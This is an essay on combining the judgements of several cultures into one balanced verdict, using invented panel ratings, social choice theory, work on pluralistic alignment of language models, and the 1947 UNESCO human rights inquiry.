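# Combining several cultural perspectives into one balanced judgement

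## What is combined, and into what

Cross-cultural synthesis means combining the judgements that people from several cultures make about one thing into a single balanced judgement. Committees face this task when their guidelines have to serve many countries, and developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face it because one model answers people everywhere. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group's judgements can yield a collective decision, covers part of the problem. Political philosophy and research on cross-cultural measurement cover other parts.

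For example, a woman with a job offer abroad asks for advice because her widowed mother can no longer live alone. Reply A tells her to take the job and arrange professional care. Reply B tells her to stay. Reply C tells her to delay and decide with the family. Five panels, each from a different culture, rate every reply from 1 (bad advice) to 5 (good advice).

| Reply | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
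| A: take the job, arrange professional care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B: stay | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C: delay, decide with the family | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These are invented ratings, and later sections reuse them. The distance between the panels is not far-fetched, though. An international survey asks people whether it is children's duty to take care of an ill parent. In the Dutch file for 2022, published by the World Values Survey (2024), about 12 per cent of the people interviewed agree and about 54 per cent disagree. In the Chinese file for 2018, from the World Values Survey (2023), about 98 per cent agree. (Both are raw counts, without the weights that would make them national estimates.)

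A *perspective* is a judgement, with or without reasons, that someone gives from within one culture, and a *panel* is a group of people who supply one culture's perspective. The *synthesiser* is the person, committee or language model that turns the perspectives into one *verdict*, which may be a rating, a choice or a written statement. An *aggregation rule* is a stated procedure for turning the panels' judgements into a verdict, such as taking the average or the majority's favourite. Different rules can produce different verdicts from the same judgements. The synthesiser's *default* is the verdict it gives without seeing any perspectives. A human adviser's default comes from upbringing and experience, and language models also have cultural defaults.

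Reducing each panel to one number is already a simplification. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate how culturally appropriate a model's replies were, and examined the 50 replies on which the raters differed most. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, and nine of them concerned family and kinship. A panel's 3 for reply C may therefore come from raters who all find it middling, or from two groups, one rating it very high and the other very low. Because the 50 replies were selected for disagreement, they don't show how often such splits occur.

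### Beliefs, evaluations, rankings and reasons

The table contains each panel's evaluation of how good each reply is. Converting these evaluations into rankings is easy but loses information. P1 and P2 rank the replies A, C, B; P3 ranks them A, B, C; and P4 and P5 rank them B, C, A. P3's ranking shows that it puts staying below leaving, but not that it gives staying a 4 and would be content with either. The advantage of rankings is that the synthesiser does not have to assume that a 4 from one panel means the same as a 4 from another.

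An evaluation depends partly on beliefs about facts, such as how good the mother's professional care would be and whether the employer will wait if the daughter delays. Two panels with the same values can rate reply A differently because they disagree about these facts, and two panels with opposed values can give it nearly the same rating.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that P4 and P5 rate reply A 1 and 2, so they seem to agree. P4 believes a daughter owes her mother her presence, so it rates leaving 1 however good the care is. P5 recognises no such duty. It would rate the reply 5 if the care were good and 1 if it were bad, and it puts the chance of good care at one in four, so its rating is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. If someone inspected the available care and convinced both panels that the chance was three in four, P5's rating would rise to ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4, while P4's would stay at 1.

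So the low ratings from P4 and P5 call for different treatment. The synthesiser should answer P5's doubt with evidence, and until that evidence is in, P5's 2 is partly a guess about care homes. No inspection can answer P4's objection, so the synthesiser has to decide how much weight to give a conviction that other panels do not share. If it averages the two ratings, any mistaken belief about care counts as though it were a moral view. The synthesiser also has to decide whose views should count on which questions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a paper on how researchers handle disagreement among the people who label data, points out that a majority vote gives everyone equal weight, while some tasks call for people who are better informed. It counts lived experience as a form of expertise. A nurse who has worked in the home knows more than most about the quality of care there,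 but that does not obviously make her a better judge of what daughters owe their mothers.

Survey evidence suggests that beliefs and values are tangled in this way for the care of parents, since answers that read as moral principle follow the local supply of care rather closely. *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) analyses how some 34,000 people in 21 EU countries responded to the statement that adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents. On a scale from 1 to 5, national averages ran from 2.59 in Finland to 4.19 in Croatia. Differences between countries made up about a fifth of the variation in the answers. How many older people in need received formal care in a country, and how good its residents thought the care was, together accounted for 71 per cent of that fifth.

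The study compares countries at one time, so it cannot establish that the Croats and the Finns share their values and differ only in their services. Kääriäinen and colleagues describe a cycle in which states build fewer services where family tradition is strong, and poor services increase the pressure on children. Values may therefore have produced the differences in services that now appear to explain them. There is also some support for services influencing values. *Cross-national Differences in Intergenerational Family Relations* reports that in countries with more beds in residential care, adult children are less inclined to help frail parents who live alone, and that this is not because parents there are healthier or less likely to share a home with a child. A synthesiser that has only the ratings cannot tell how much P4's rating of 1 would change if the care system improved, so it has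 to ask for reasons.

People who agree can also have different reasons. In *Cross-cultural metathemes of Chinese and Japanese university students' perspective on parental care*, students from both countries expected to look after their parents. Some Chinese students cited filial duty, some in both groups spoke of repaying their upbringing, and some Japanese students feared what people would say if a parent went into a nursing home. The fear of gossip would no longer apply to a student who moved to a city where nobody gossips, but a debt to parents would. *Developing a scale for examining the perspective of university students* finds a similar separation statistically. In its Japanese questionnaire, a "blood-based sense of mission" to care for parents and distrust of care by others form separate factors, so a panel could be asked about each.

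In the theory of collective choice, the Pareto principle states that if all members of a society prefer one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle treats agreement on a preference alone the same as agreement on both the preference and the reasons for it. He calls agreement without shared reasons spurious unanimity, and denies that society is bound to respect it. He adds that the objection is strongest when the outcome is uncertain, because people can then disagree about both the probabilities and the values and still prefer the same option.

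Reply C invites this. Suppose one relative wants the daughter to stay and another wants her to go. Each would give 5 to the outcome they want, 1 to the other, and 4 to a fixed compromise, a one-year contract abroad. Each is also 90 per cent sure that the family discussion will go their way. Delay is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 to both, and both prefer it to the compromise. But they cannot both be right about the family. If the true chance that she stays is *q*, delay is worth 1 + 4*q* to the first relative and 5 − 4*q* to the second. These values add up to 6 whatever *q* is, so if the two relatives shared a forecast, at least one of them would value delay at 3 or less and would prefer the compromise. The figures are again an illustration, but the mechanism is general. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a group of theorems to this mechanism, on why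 preferences are hard to aggregate when people cannot put exact probabilities on outcomes. A synthesiser who reports that everybody favours delay is right about the ratings but has told the daughter very little about what she should do.

Philosophers dispute where the line between facts and values lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains that moral realists can treat a moral dispute as a conflict between beliefs, at most one of which is true, just like a dispute about the age of the Earth. Non-cognitivists, who deny that moral convictions are beliefs, treat it as a conflict of attitudes. The synthesiser can leave this question open, because in practice it only needs to identify which evidence, if any, would change a panel's rating.

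### Alternatives to a single verdict

The synthesiser might also decline to combine anything. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to respond to people who disagree, none of which requires a single verdict.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For a question *x*, the window *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic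 model gives the whole set or one text that synthesises it. The daughter would read the case for leaving, for staying and for delaying. Somebody still has to decide which answers fall inside the window, for instance by setting a minimum level of support. For example, if a reply needs a 4 or better from at least two panels, all three replies in the table qualify, but if it needs three panels, reply C drops out. A badly drawn window produces false balance by presenting a fringe view as the equal of a common one. The format also needs long answers and cannot be reduced to a score.

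**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has specified. If the daughter says she lives by the traditions of P4's culture, the model advises her as P4 would and tells her to stay. A broad label such as a nationality hides differences among the people it covers, so the model may caricature them. The label can also change the model's answer without making it right. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore ask for a comparison with what members of the group really say, to check that the label brings the model closer to them than its "unconditioned behaviour" was. "Unconditioned behaviour" is close to what "default" means here.

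**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. As an illustration, if each of the five panels names its favourite and counts once, the model would recommend reply A in 60 per cent of conversations, reply B in 40 per cent and reply C never. Researchers need this to simulate a survey, but for a person in difficulty it amounts to a lottery. A model can also match the overall distribution while being wrong about every group. In an invented example by Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still matches the overall rate of 50 per cent.

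The first of these approaches is probably best for the daughter. She has to make the decision herself, and an adviser has no obligation to make it for her.

### When one verdict is needed

Anyone who has to act on the replies or grade them is in a different position. Wu and Bodhwani grant that aggregation is useful when a system must choose an action. Moderation is the clearest case, since a post either stays up or comes down. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) had a language model play people of ten national backgrounds and judge, yes or no, whether pieces of content were appropriate. The German and Russian personas agreed less than 70 per cent of the time, as did the French and Russian ones. These answers reflect a model's impressions of each nationality, so they are only indirect evidence about the people themselves. Still, a platform with one rule for all its users would have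 to decide every such case one way or the other.

Scoring and ranking models also requires a single verdict. A benchmark, a set of test questions for comparing models, usually marks answers against a key, and for cultural questions a vote tends to decide that key. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) names six benchmarks, including NormAd and Social Chemistry 101, that take the majority's judgement as the correct answer. It objects that this treats disagreement as noise when it is a normal part of cultural life.

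Training can also combine people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping a model's behaviour, people rate sample replies. The developer uses the ratings to build a reward signal that gives each reply one number, and training pushes the model towards replies with higher numbers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several replies each have majority support, picking one winner overstates its lead, and that the gaps between the top replies shrink considerably once all the supported ones count. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such tuning and found that most had moved away from the distribution of human answers. For one version of LLaMA2, an open model from 2023, the distance from Japanese respondents' answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55, on a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. They tested a handful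 of models that are now old, and present the result as an initial indication.

Most work under the heading of pluralism ends in a single verdict all the same. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds a common thread in the methods: they gather preferences from a group and aggregate them into one choice. In the notation of Sorensen and colleagues, each member *j* of a jury assigns a number to a reply *y* to a question *x*, and a function *w* turns these into one:

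*w*(*x*, *y*) = *w*(*j*₁(*x*, *y*), …, *j*ₙ(*x*, *y*))

For reply A the inputs are 5, 5, 5, 1 and 2, and *w* is the aggregation rule. Using the formula means assuming that the jurors' numbers lie on a common scale and that a gain for one juror can make up for a loss to another. Sorensen and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. Choices other than *w* also matter. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports experiments in which the trained model's behaviour depended on who rated the replies, the rating scale and how disagreement was treated.

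Anyone who needs one verdict therefore has to settle several things in order. The first is what would make the verdict balanced. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned with human values without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Calling a verdict "balanced" requires the same three details. The next steps are to choose the cultures and the people who speak for them, and then to make their ratings comparable. Only then can the synthesiser sensibly choose an aggregation rule, knowing what no rule can deliver, and put the result into words. The last step is to check whether the verdict came from the panels or from the synthesiser's default, and whether it is any good when there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

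## What a balanced synthesis would have to be

People who call a verdict balanced may be using any of at least five standards. Which of the three replies is best, given the panels' ratings, depends on the standard.

| Standard | What it requires | Reply it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mention | Every panel's view gets the same space in the text | Any of them |
| Equal influence | The same change in any panel's rating moves the verdict by the same amount | A, if the rule is the average |
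| Influence in proportion to population | A panel's weight is its culture's share of the people concerned | B, if P4 and P5 stand for most people |
| Acceptability to every panel | No panel rates the reply below a stated minimum | C, if the minimum is 3 |
| Independence from the default | A synthesiser with a different default would reach the same verdict | Whichever reply the rule selects |

The figures behind this table are illustrative. Reply A averages 3.6, reply C 3.4 and reply B 3.2, so a synthesiser that averages picks reply A, which tells the daughter to leave. A one-point change by any of the five panels moves an average by 0.2, but the panels don't have equal influence on the choice. If the synthesiser drops P1 or P2, reply B wins, and if it drops P3, reply C wins. Dropping P4 or P5 only increases reply A's lead.

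Now suppose that P1 and P2 each stand for 5 per cent of the people concerned, P3 for 10 per cent, and P4 and P5 for 40 per cent each. The weighted averages are 2.2 for A, 4.5 for B and 3.8 for C, and the daughter stays. Weighting by population treats persons as equals, rather than cultures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) faces the same choice when he considers whether individuals or states should vote on principles for AI.

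Reply C is the only one that no panel rates below 3. If the minimum were 4, no reply would pass. Acceptability gives every panel a veto, and it tends to favour advice that nobody minds over advice that many people think excellent. Equal mention is much weaker. A text can give each panel eighty words and then recommend any of the three replies, though a reader would at least learn who disagrees. (Researchers have turned something close to equal mention into a score for written summaries.)

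Independence from the default is the hardest standard to check by reading the verdict. Let *r* be the panels' average rating of a reply, *d* the synthesiser's own default rating of it, and *k* the weight that the synthesiser gives its default, perhaps without knowing it. The verdict is then

*V* = (1 − *k*)*r* + *kd*

Suppose the synthesiser is a cautious adviser whose default is 5 for reply C and 2 for the others. With *k* at one half, reply C wins with 4.2, against 2.8 for A and 2.6 for B. The panels still have equal influence, at 0.1 each, but the default has five times as much, at 0.5. Even a small *k* changes the winner, because reply C overtakes reply A once *k* passes 0.0625. The verdict looks like a compromise, so the default's influence would be easy to miss. However, a synthesiser that always copied P4 would be independent of its default, and most people wouldn't consider it balanced.

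### The case against neutrality

Anyone who hopes for a neutral way to choose among these standards has to answer the claims that values have no common measure, so no weighting of them is the correct one, and that everyone who combines perspectives judges from one of their own.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas and political philosopher, is the usual source for the claim that no single scale can rank liberty, equality, mercy, loyalty and the other fundamental values. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this claim to utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome and so put all outcomes in one order. If Berlin is right, human values as a whole have no such order, and any set of weights that produces one is arbitrary. More data would not help, because there would be no correct weights to discover.

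According to Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, philosophers use "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, separate two of them. Values such as liberty and equality may be incommensurable, meaning that they do not reduce to a common measure. Options, such as studying law or studying philosophy, may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The panels rate options, and some replies are plainly worse than others even if a daughter's presence and her career share no measure. Suppose a reply D told her to leave without arranging any care, and all five panels rated it 1. Every panel rates reply C higher, so the synthesiser could discard D without weighing one value against another.

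A comparison also needs to state the respect in which things are being compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers think a comparison makes no sense otherwise. Two careers, for example, may be incommensurable in the sense of purpose they give but comparable in financial security. The panels only had to say whether each reply was good advice, so P1 may have rated the daughter's prospects and P4 her decency. In that case, part of their conflict comes from the wording of the question, and a better question would remove that part.

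Some cases remain hard even when the question is improved. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par". Carlson, in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, explains this as meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson (2015), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's argument into three parts: for some pairs, none of the usual three relations holds (better, worse, equally good), these pairs are still comparable, and vagueness does not explain them.

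A common test for the first part is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a rater cannot rank either staying or leaving above the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make leaving better. For many people the higher salary would not decide the matter, so the two were not equal. Chang uses a chain of small changes to argue that such options are still comparable. Staying is clearly better than leaving for a miserable job and never visiting. Suppose the job and the visits then improve in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until they match the real offer. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, staying is comparable with the real offer too. Andersson raises a concern about this argument, and it does resemble the old puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald. Anyone who distrusts the reasoning in the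 puzzle has some reason to distrust the chain. Other philosophers think the hard cases are simply vague.

If Chang is right, a five-point scale gives raters no way to record that two options are on a par. Raters who think so will probably give both the same number. The average will then count the two as exactly equal, so any small difference in other scores will decide between them. Reply A leads reply C by 0.2, which is one point from one panel. If A and C are on a par, that point does not make A the better advice. The synthesiser may still choose A, but it needs another reason, such as dividing influence fairly, and it should not present A as the best answer.

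The synthesiser could try to avoid weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all criteria. Engineers call this set the Pareto frontier. If each panel is treated as one criterion, replies A, B and C all belong to it. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the weighting, because when the system has to act, it must apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. Asking a human works in the daughter's case, but not for a system that moderates a million posts.

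So the argument from Berlin and Chang succeeds against anyone who claims to have derived the weights from the values themselves, but it does not make every weighting equally defensible. Dividing influence fairly among people does not require knowing how much of one value equals how much of another. A synthesiser that gave P4 no weight because its view was inconvenient would wrong the people in P4, whatever the relation between loyalty and liberty.

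It is easier to show that every synthesiser judges from a particular standpoint. A synthesiser decides which cultures get a panel, words the question, and settles that a 3 counts as acceptable. Publishing the arithmetic does not remove these choices. LaCroix similarly argues that AI systems can perform almost perfectly, be open to inspection, and still pursue one group's goals at the expense of others. But these choices don't imply that the synthesiser's upbringing must affect the verdict. Replacing the synthesiser while keeping the panels' ratings would show how far the verdict moves, and if *k* is zero, upbringing makes no difference at that stage. Someone must still choose the rule, and someone must decide who that is. Theorems in social choice theory show that no rule has every property one might want.

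### Consensus and fair procedure

Political philosophers ask what people with different values could agree on, which requires neither a common scale nor a neutral standpoint. John Rawls described an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principles for one limited subject, each for reasons from their own religion or philosophy, while continuing to disagree about the rest.

Gabriel applied this to AI. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everybody by evidence and reason, so building that theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore seeks a fair way to choose principles while the disagreement lasts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise concludes that people have to settle the principles collectively. It sorts earlier proposals into two groups, those that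 aggregate opinions by social choice and those based on the hope that different perspectives would converge under ideal conditions. Overlapping consensus belongs to neither group, because it doesn't add up opinions or require people to change their outlooks.

Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have worked well. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel also says that rights against being harmed have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to receive goods and services would settle more but have less support. In the daughter's case, a right against violence would stop her relatives from locking her in the house, and a right to health care would mean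 that somebody must look after her mother. But replies A, B and C are all compatible with both rights.

Agreement on wording can also hide disagreement on substance. Gabriel cites an analysis by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. It found that the documents converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) but diverged on what the principles mean, whom they bind and how to apply them. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. If the five panels signed the sentence "a daughter should see that her mother is well cared for", they would also mean different things by it, since P1 would think a good nurse satisfies it and P4 would not.

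Gabriel therefore thinks it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI. A real one would have to be intercultural and inclusive, give concrete guidance, and be stable, so that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Requiring stability helps guard against Mongin's spurious unanimity, since the two relatives who favour delay would stop agreeing once the family discussion ended. P4 might instead accept delay because it keeps the mother with her family for now, and P1 because it leaves the decision with the daughter. Neither reason depends on a forecast that the other panel would dispute, and the agreement could survive after each panel learned the other's reason.

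Rawls also proposed using a procedure instead of an impartial person. People choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so nobody can deliberately choose principles that favour themselves. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would also want human control of AI and priority for the worst-off.

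On the invented ratings, the veil doesn't settle which reply to choose. A chooser who wants the highest expected rating picks reply A, at 3.6, if they have an equal chance of belonging to any panel. If they have an equal chance of being any *person*, with the populations assumed above, they pick reply B, at 4.5. A chooser who most fears the worst position picks reply C, since nobody rates it below 3. The veil usefully removes self-interest from the choice, but these three choices match three of the standards of balance, and somebody still has to specify what the choosers don't know and how cautious they are.

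A vote or a public discussion is another procedure. Gabriel thinks it can give principles legitimacy because real people have endorsed them, whereas the veil of ignorance yields only what imaginary people would endorse. He sees a risk of regress, since the participants first need rules for voting. He also wants any process to allow for widespread moral error, because societies have often accepted serious injustices. A synthesis can therefore be morally wrong even if the procedure is fair and the result is acceptable to every panel.

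### The UNESCO inquiry

In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used a questionnaire to look for such a consensus. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the effort in *Human Rights Back to the Future* (The UNESCO Courier, 2018). The UN had set up a Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt to prepare a bill of rights, but nobody had decided where its principles should come from. UNESCO's first General Conference instructed its staff to clarify those principles. Jacques Havet, a young French philosopher, ran the project. Julian Huxley, the director-general, hoped for a "single world culture" with its own philosophy.

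In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to individuals, social institutions and state organisations. Each came with a short history of rights declarations and a list of specific rights to consider. Around sixty replies arrived, a response rate of 35 to 40 per cent. Respondents included Mahatma Gandhi, the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, the novelist Aldous Huxley, the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir and the composer Arnold Schoenberg.

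A committee of eight met in Paris in late June to evaluate the replies. E. H. Carr, the British historian, chaired it, and Richard McKeon, an American philosopher, was its rapporteur. The other members were Pierre Auger, Georges Friedmann, Étienne Gilson, Harold Laski, Luc Somerhausen and Lo Chung-Shu. Lo, who was Chinese, was the only member from outside Europe and the United States, and both he and Laski had submitted replies. The committee reached its synthesis by discussion, and in August it sent the commission a report announcing common principles. Goodale writes in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, which opens his 2018 edition of the documents, that readers of UNESCO's own 1949 volume could not tell how many questionnaires had gone out, who had authorised the survey or what criteria the committee had used to analyse the answers.

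The commission considered the report in a closed session in December 1947. Most of its members had not known that the survey existed, and some were angry. They voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to circulate the report to member states or use it in drafting. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* attributes the failure largely to stronger institutional and political forces on the American side of the young UN system. Because the commission was protecting its own role, its vote is poor evidence against the committee's conclusions. The vote does strongly suggest that the inquiry did not supply the foundations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, calls UNESCO's contribution to that document insignificant.

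The inquiry's best-known interpretation came from Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher who introduced the 1949 volume. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* retells an anecdote from his 1951 book, in which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why". Maritain thought that people who share no theory of the world can still share practical principles of action. He regarded his own justification of human rights as the only sound one and expected a rationalist to say the same of a rival justification, but he didn't think this would stop them from drafting a list together.

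This is a convincing description of how committees reach agreement. It works less well as a basis for later decisions, because people need the reasons when two rights conflict or a new case comes up. P4 and P5 both reject reply A, but their agreement lasts only until somebody inspects the care home. Maritain's account also applies only to people who have already accepted the democratic charter, so their agreement cannot show that those who reject the charter would join. His part in the drafting seems to have been slight. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes brief appearances and formal mentions.

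For decades few people wrote about the survey. *The Myth of Universality* (Goodale, 2018) examines how scholars rediscovered it in the late 1990s as apparent empirical proof that human rights are universal. In 2005, a political theorist told Goodale that UNESCO had found the principles of human rights in all the world's cultures. The theorist's source was Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New*, which relied on the 1949 volume.

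Goodale went to archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston. The 1949 volume prints 30 replies, and he found 22 more, along with several refusals from people who explained their reasons. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, had declined because "we are finished with the era of passing general resolutions". Many on the left regarded rights as an outdated eighteenth-century idea. The British critic Herbert Read did reply, but wrote that "rights and freedoms don't seem to me to exist on the universal scale". Goodale concludes that it is implausible to claim the survey demonstrated universality.

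That conclusion seems right, and the numbers alone are nearly enough to establish it. UNESCO chose whom to ask, fewer than half answered, and an editor then chose about half of the answers for print. People who thought the question misconceived were especially likely to drop out, and their silence could later be mistaken for agreement. The questionnaire started from a list of rights. Much of the world was still under colonial rule, and UNESCO's *Human Rights* (1949) treated "dependent peoples" as a special topic, in a list that also included law-breakers. The essay on the colonised that the Courier reprints is by Leonard Barnes, who was British. Huxley's hope for a world philosophy amounts to a default in the sense used here, and the committee's finding agreed with it. Nothing in the procedure would have prevented the hope from producing the finding, though this does not prove that it did.

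Havet defended the inquiry, claiming that the replies represented "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". That is hard to believe of sixty letters, but The UNESCO Courier still argues that the Declaration is Western in form and universal in substance, and Goodale himself accepts that the survey captured a range of views arguably wider than the commission's own. The survey is valuable as a collection of what thoughtful people believed in 1947, but problems began when readers treated it as a measurement of world opinion.

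The sharpest dissent came from anthropologists. Late in 1947 the journal *American Anthropologist* printed a "Statement on Human Rights" that the American Anthropological Association claimed to have submitted to the commission. According to Goodale, the statement stressed that the anthropological evidence did not support a claim that human rights are universal. Goodale found a letter in the association's papers from the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, which shows that the statement was a revised version of a draft Herskovits had sent to UNESCO's committee. The 1949 volume does not mention it.

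Herskovits doubted that the committee's task made sense, so a synthesiser who has undertaken to list common principles cannot simply combine his reply with the others. His position also has a difficulty. The essay of his that the Courier reprints is titled "Individual rights and respect for all cultures", and a demand to respect all cultures is itself addressed to all of them. His evidence also concerns what cultures already believe, not what they could come to accept. This difference matters for the Declaration. Hoover writes in *Rereading the UDHR* that one conception of human rights bases their authority on a moral nature common to all humanity, and that lasting ethical diversity threatens to reduce such authority to coercion. If the authority rests on an agreement instead, diversity does not refute it, but somebody has to obtain that agreement, and sixty replies to a questionnaire fall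 far short of one.

### What remains without perfect neutrality

A synthesiser that gives up the claim to neutrality can still declare its choices. In the daughter's case, it might write that it asked five panels, gave them equal standing, and recommends reply C because C's lowest rating is higher than that of either other reply. It should add that averaging would have favoured leaving, and that population weights might have favoured staying. Critics can then see which choices to dispute, which readers of the 1949 volume could not. The declaration should be dated and invite challenges, because Spizzirri sees the main danger in a specification that no longer changes in response to what it governs. Gabriel's warning about moral error supports the same precaution.

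A synthesis can also measure how much each panel influences its recommendation. Choosing the reply whose lowest rating is highest gives C, even if any one panel is removed. Removing both P4 and P5 changes the choice to A, and removing both P1 and P2 changes it to B. Choosing the reply with the highest average gives A, but removing P1, P2 or P3 alone changes that result. The lowest-rating rule's greater stability doesn't make it fairer, but the test shows the daughter how much the advice depends on any single culture. Repeating the test with synthesisers who have different defaults would give an estimate of *k*.

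A balanced synthesis can also offer reasons that each panel could accept, which is a higher standard than a reply each panel would rate as tolerable. "Most of the others reject your idea of duty" gives P4 no such reason, but "your mother stays with her family while you decide" may. The synthesiser is a poor judge of what the panels could accept, so it should show them the reasons and ask. Sometimes it will find no reasons that every panel could accept. If A and B were the only replies available, for example, at least one panel would have rated the chosen reply 1. The synthesiser should then say which panel it is overruling and why.

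## Choosing the cultures, their speakers and their weights

The five panels in the ratings table have no names, so the table doesn't show an early decision about what kind of group each panel represents. P4 could represent a nation, the speakers of a language, the followers of a religion or a whole region, and each choice would bring in different people.

Most cross-cultural research uses nations as its unit of culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, give the reasons: schools, media and political institutions largely follow national borders, crossing those borders was slow and expensive for most of history, and many economic statistics exist only by country. They also state two conditions for treating a country as a culture. Its residents must have similar values, and those values must differ from the values of people elsewhere.

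To see how far this holds, they pooled 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who scored countries on work-related values. About 80 per cent of the variation in values was between people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for the rest, from 16.6 per cent for individualism to 20.8 per cent for power distance, roughly the acceptance of unequal power. The answers on care for parents that Kääriäinen and colleagues analysed show a similar split.

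To see what 80 per cent means, suppose one country's average lies one standard deviation above the average of all countries and another's lies one standard deviation below, which is a fairly wide gap. If people's values follow a bell curve within each country, a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one in about 76 per cent of pairs. Guessing from nationality which person scores higher would be wrong in the other 24 per cent.

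So one person is a poor spokesman for a country, but a panel can be a good one. If *n* people come from each country at random, the share of the variation among panel averages that reflects real differences between countries is

*R*(*n*) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 4)

This gives 0.2 for one person, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. National averages can therefore be accurate even though they describe few of the people included in them.

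### Other ways to draw the groups

National borders often have little to do with culture. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. They suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies. Greenfield (2013) similarly argues that people share values with others in a similar social position, whether or not they live in the same country. On this view, nurses in Manila and Rotterdam might belong on one panel and a landowner in Manila on another.

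Cultures could also be defined by religion. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) found in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* that members of a world religion resemble one another culturally even when they live in different countries. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, their data came from 243,118 people in 88 countries. Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus and Druze were much less similar. A separate Christian panel might therefore add less to a synthesis than a Hindu one.

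Language is a convenient way for developers to identify cultures because they already sort their text by it, but it is a rough guide. Arabic speakers live in more than twenty countries, and Switzerland has large numbers of German, French and Italian speakers.

Grouping cultures into regional clusters keeps the list short. GLOBE, a large study of culture and leadership, sorted 62 societies into ten clusters: Anglo, Latin Europe, Nordic Europe, Germanic Europe, Eastern Europe, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia. Societies in the same cluster can still differ greatly, as Iran and the Philippines do in Southern Asia. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel instead place countries on a map with two axes. According to the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values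 and the other from survival to self-expression, and each condenses the answers to many survey questions. The map's zones mix religion, philosophy and geography, with names such as Protestant Europe, Confucian and Latin America.

A synthesiser could also ignore labels and group people by their answers. *Endogenous Partitions*, a working paper, does this on the assumption that people prefer to interact with others who share their views. The groups will differ in their values, but only because the method sorts people by their answers. They also have no names that a recruiter could use, and nobody has agreed to be represented as a member of one.

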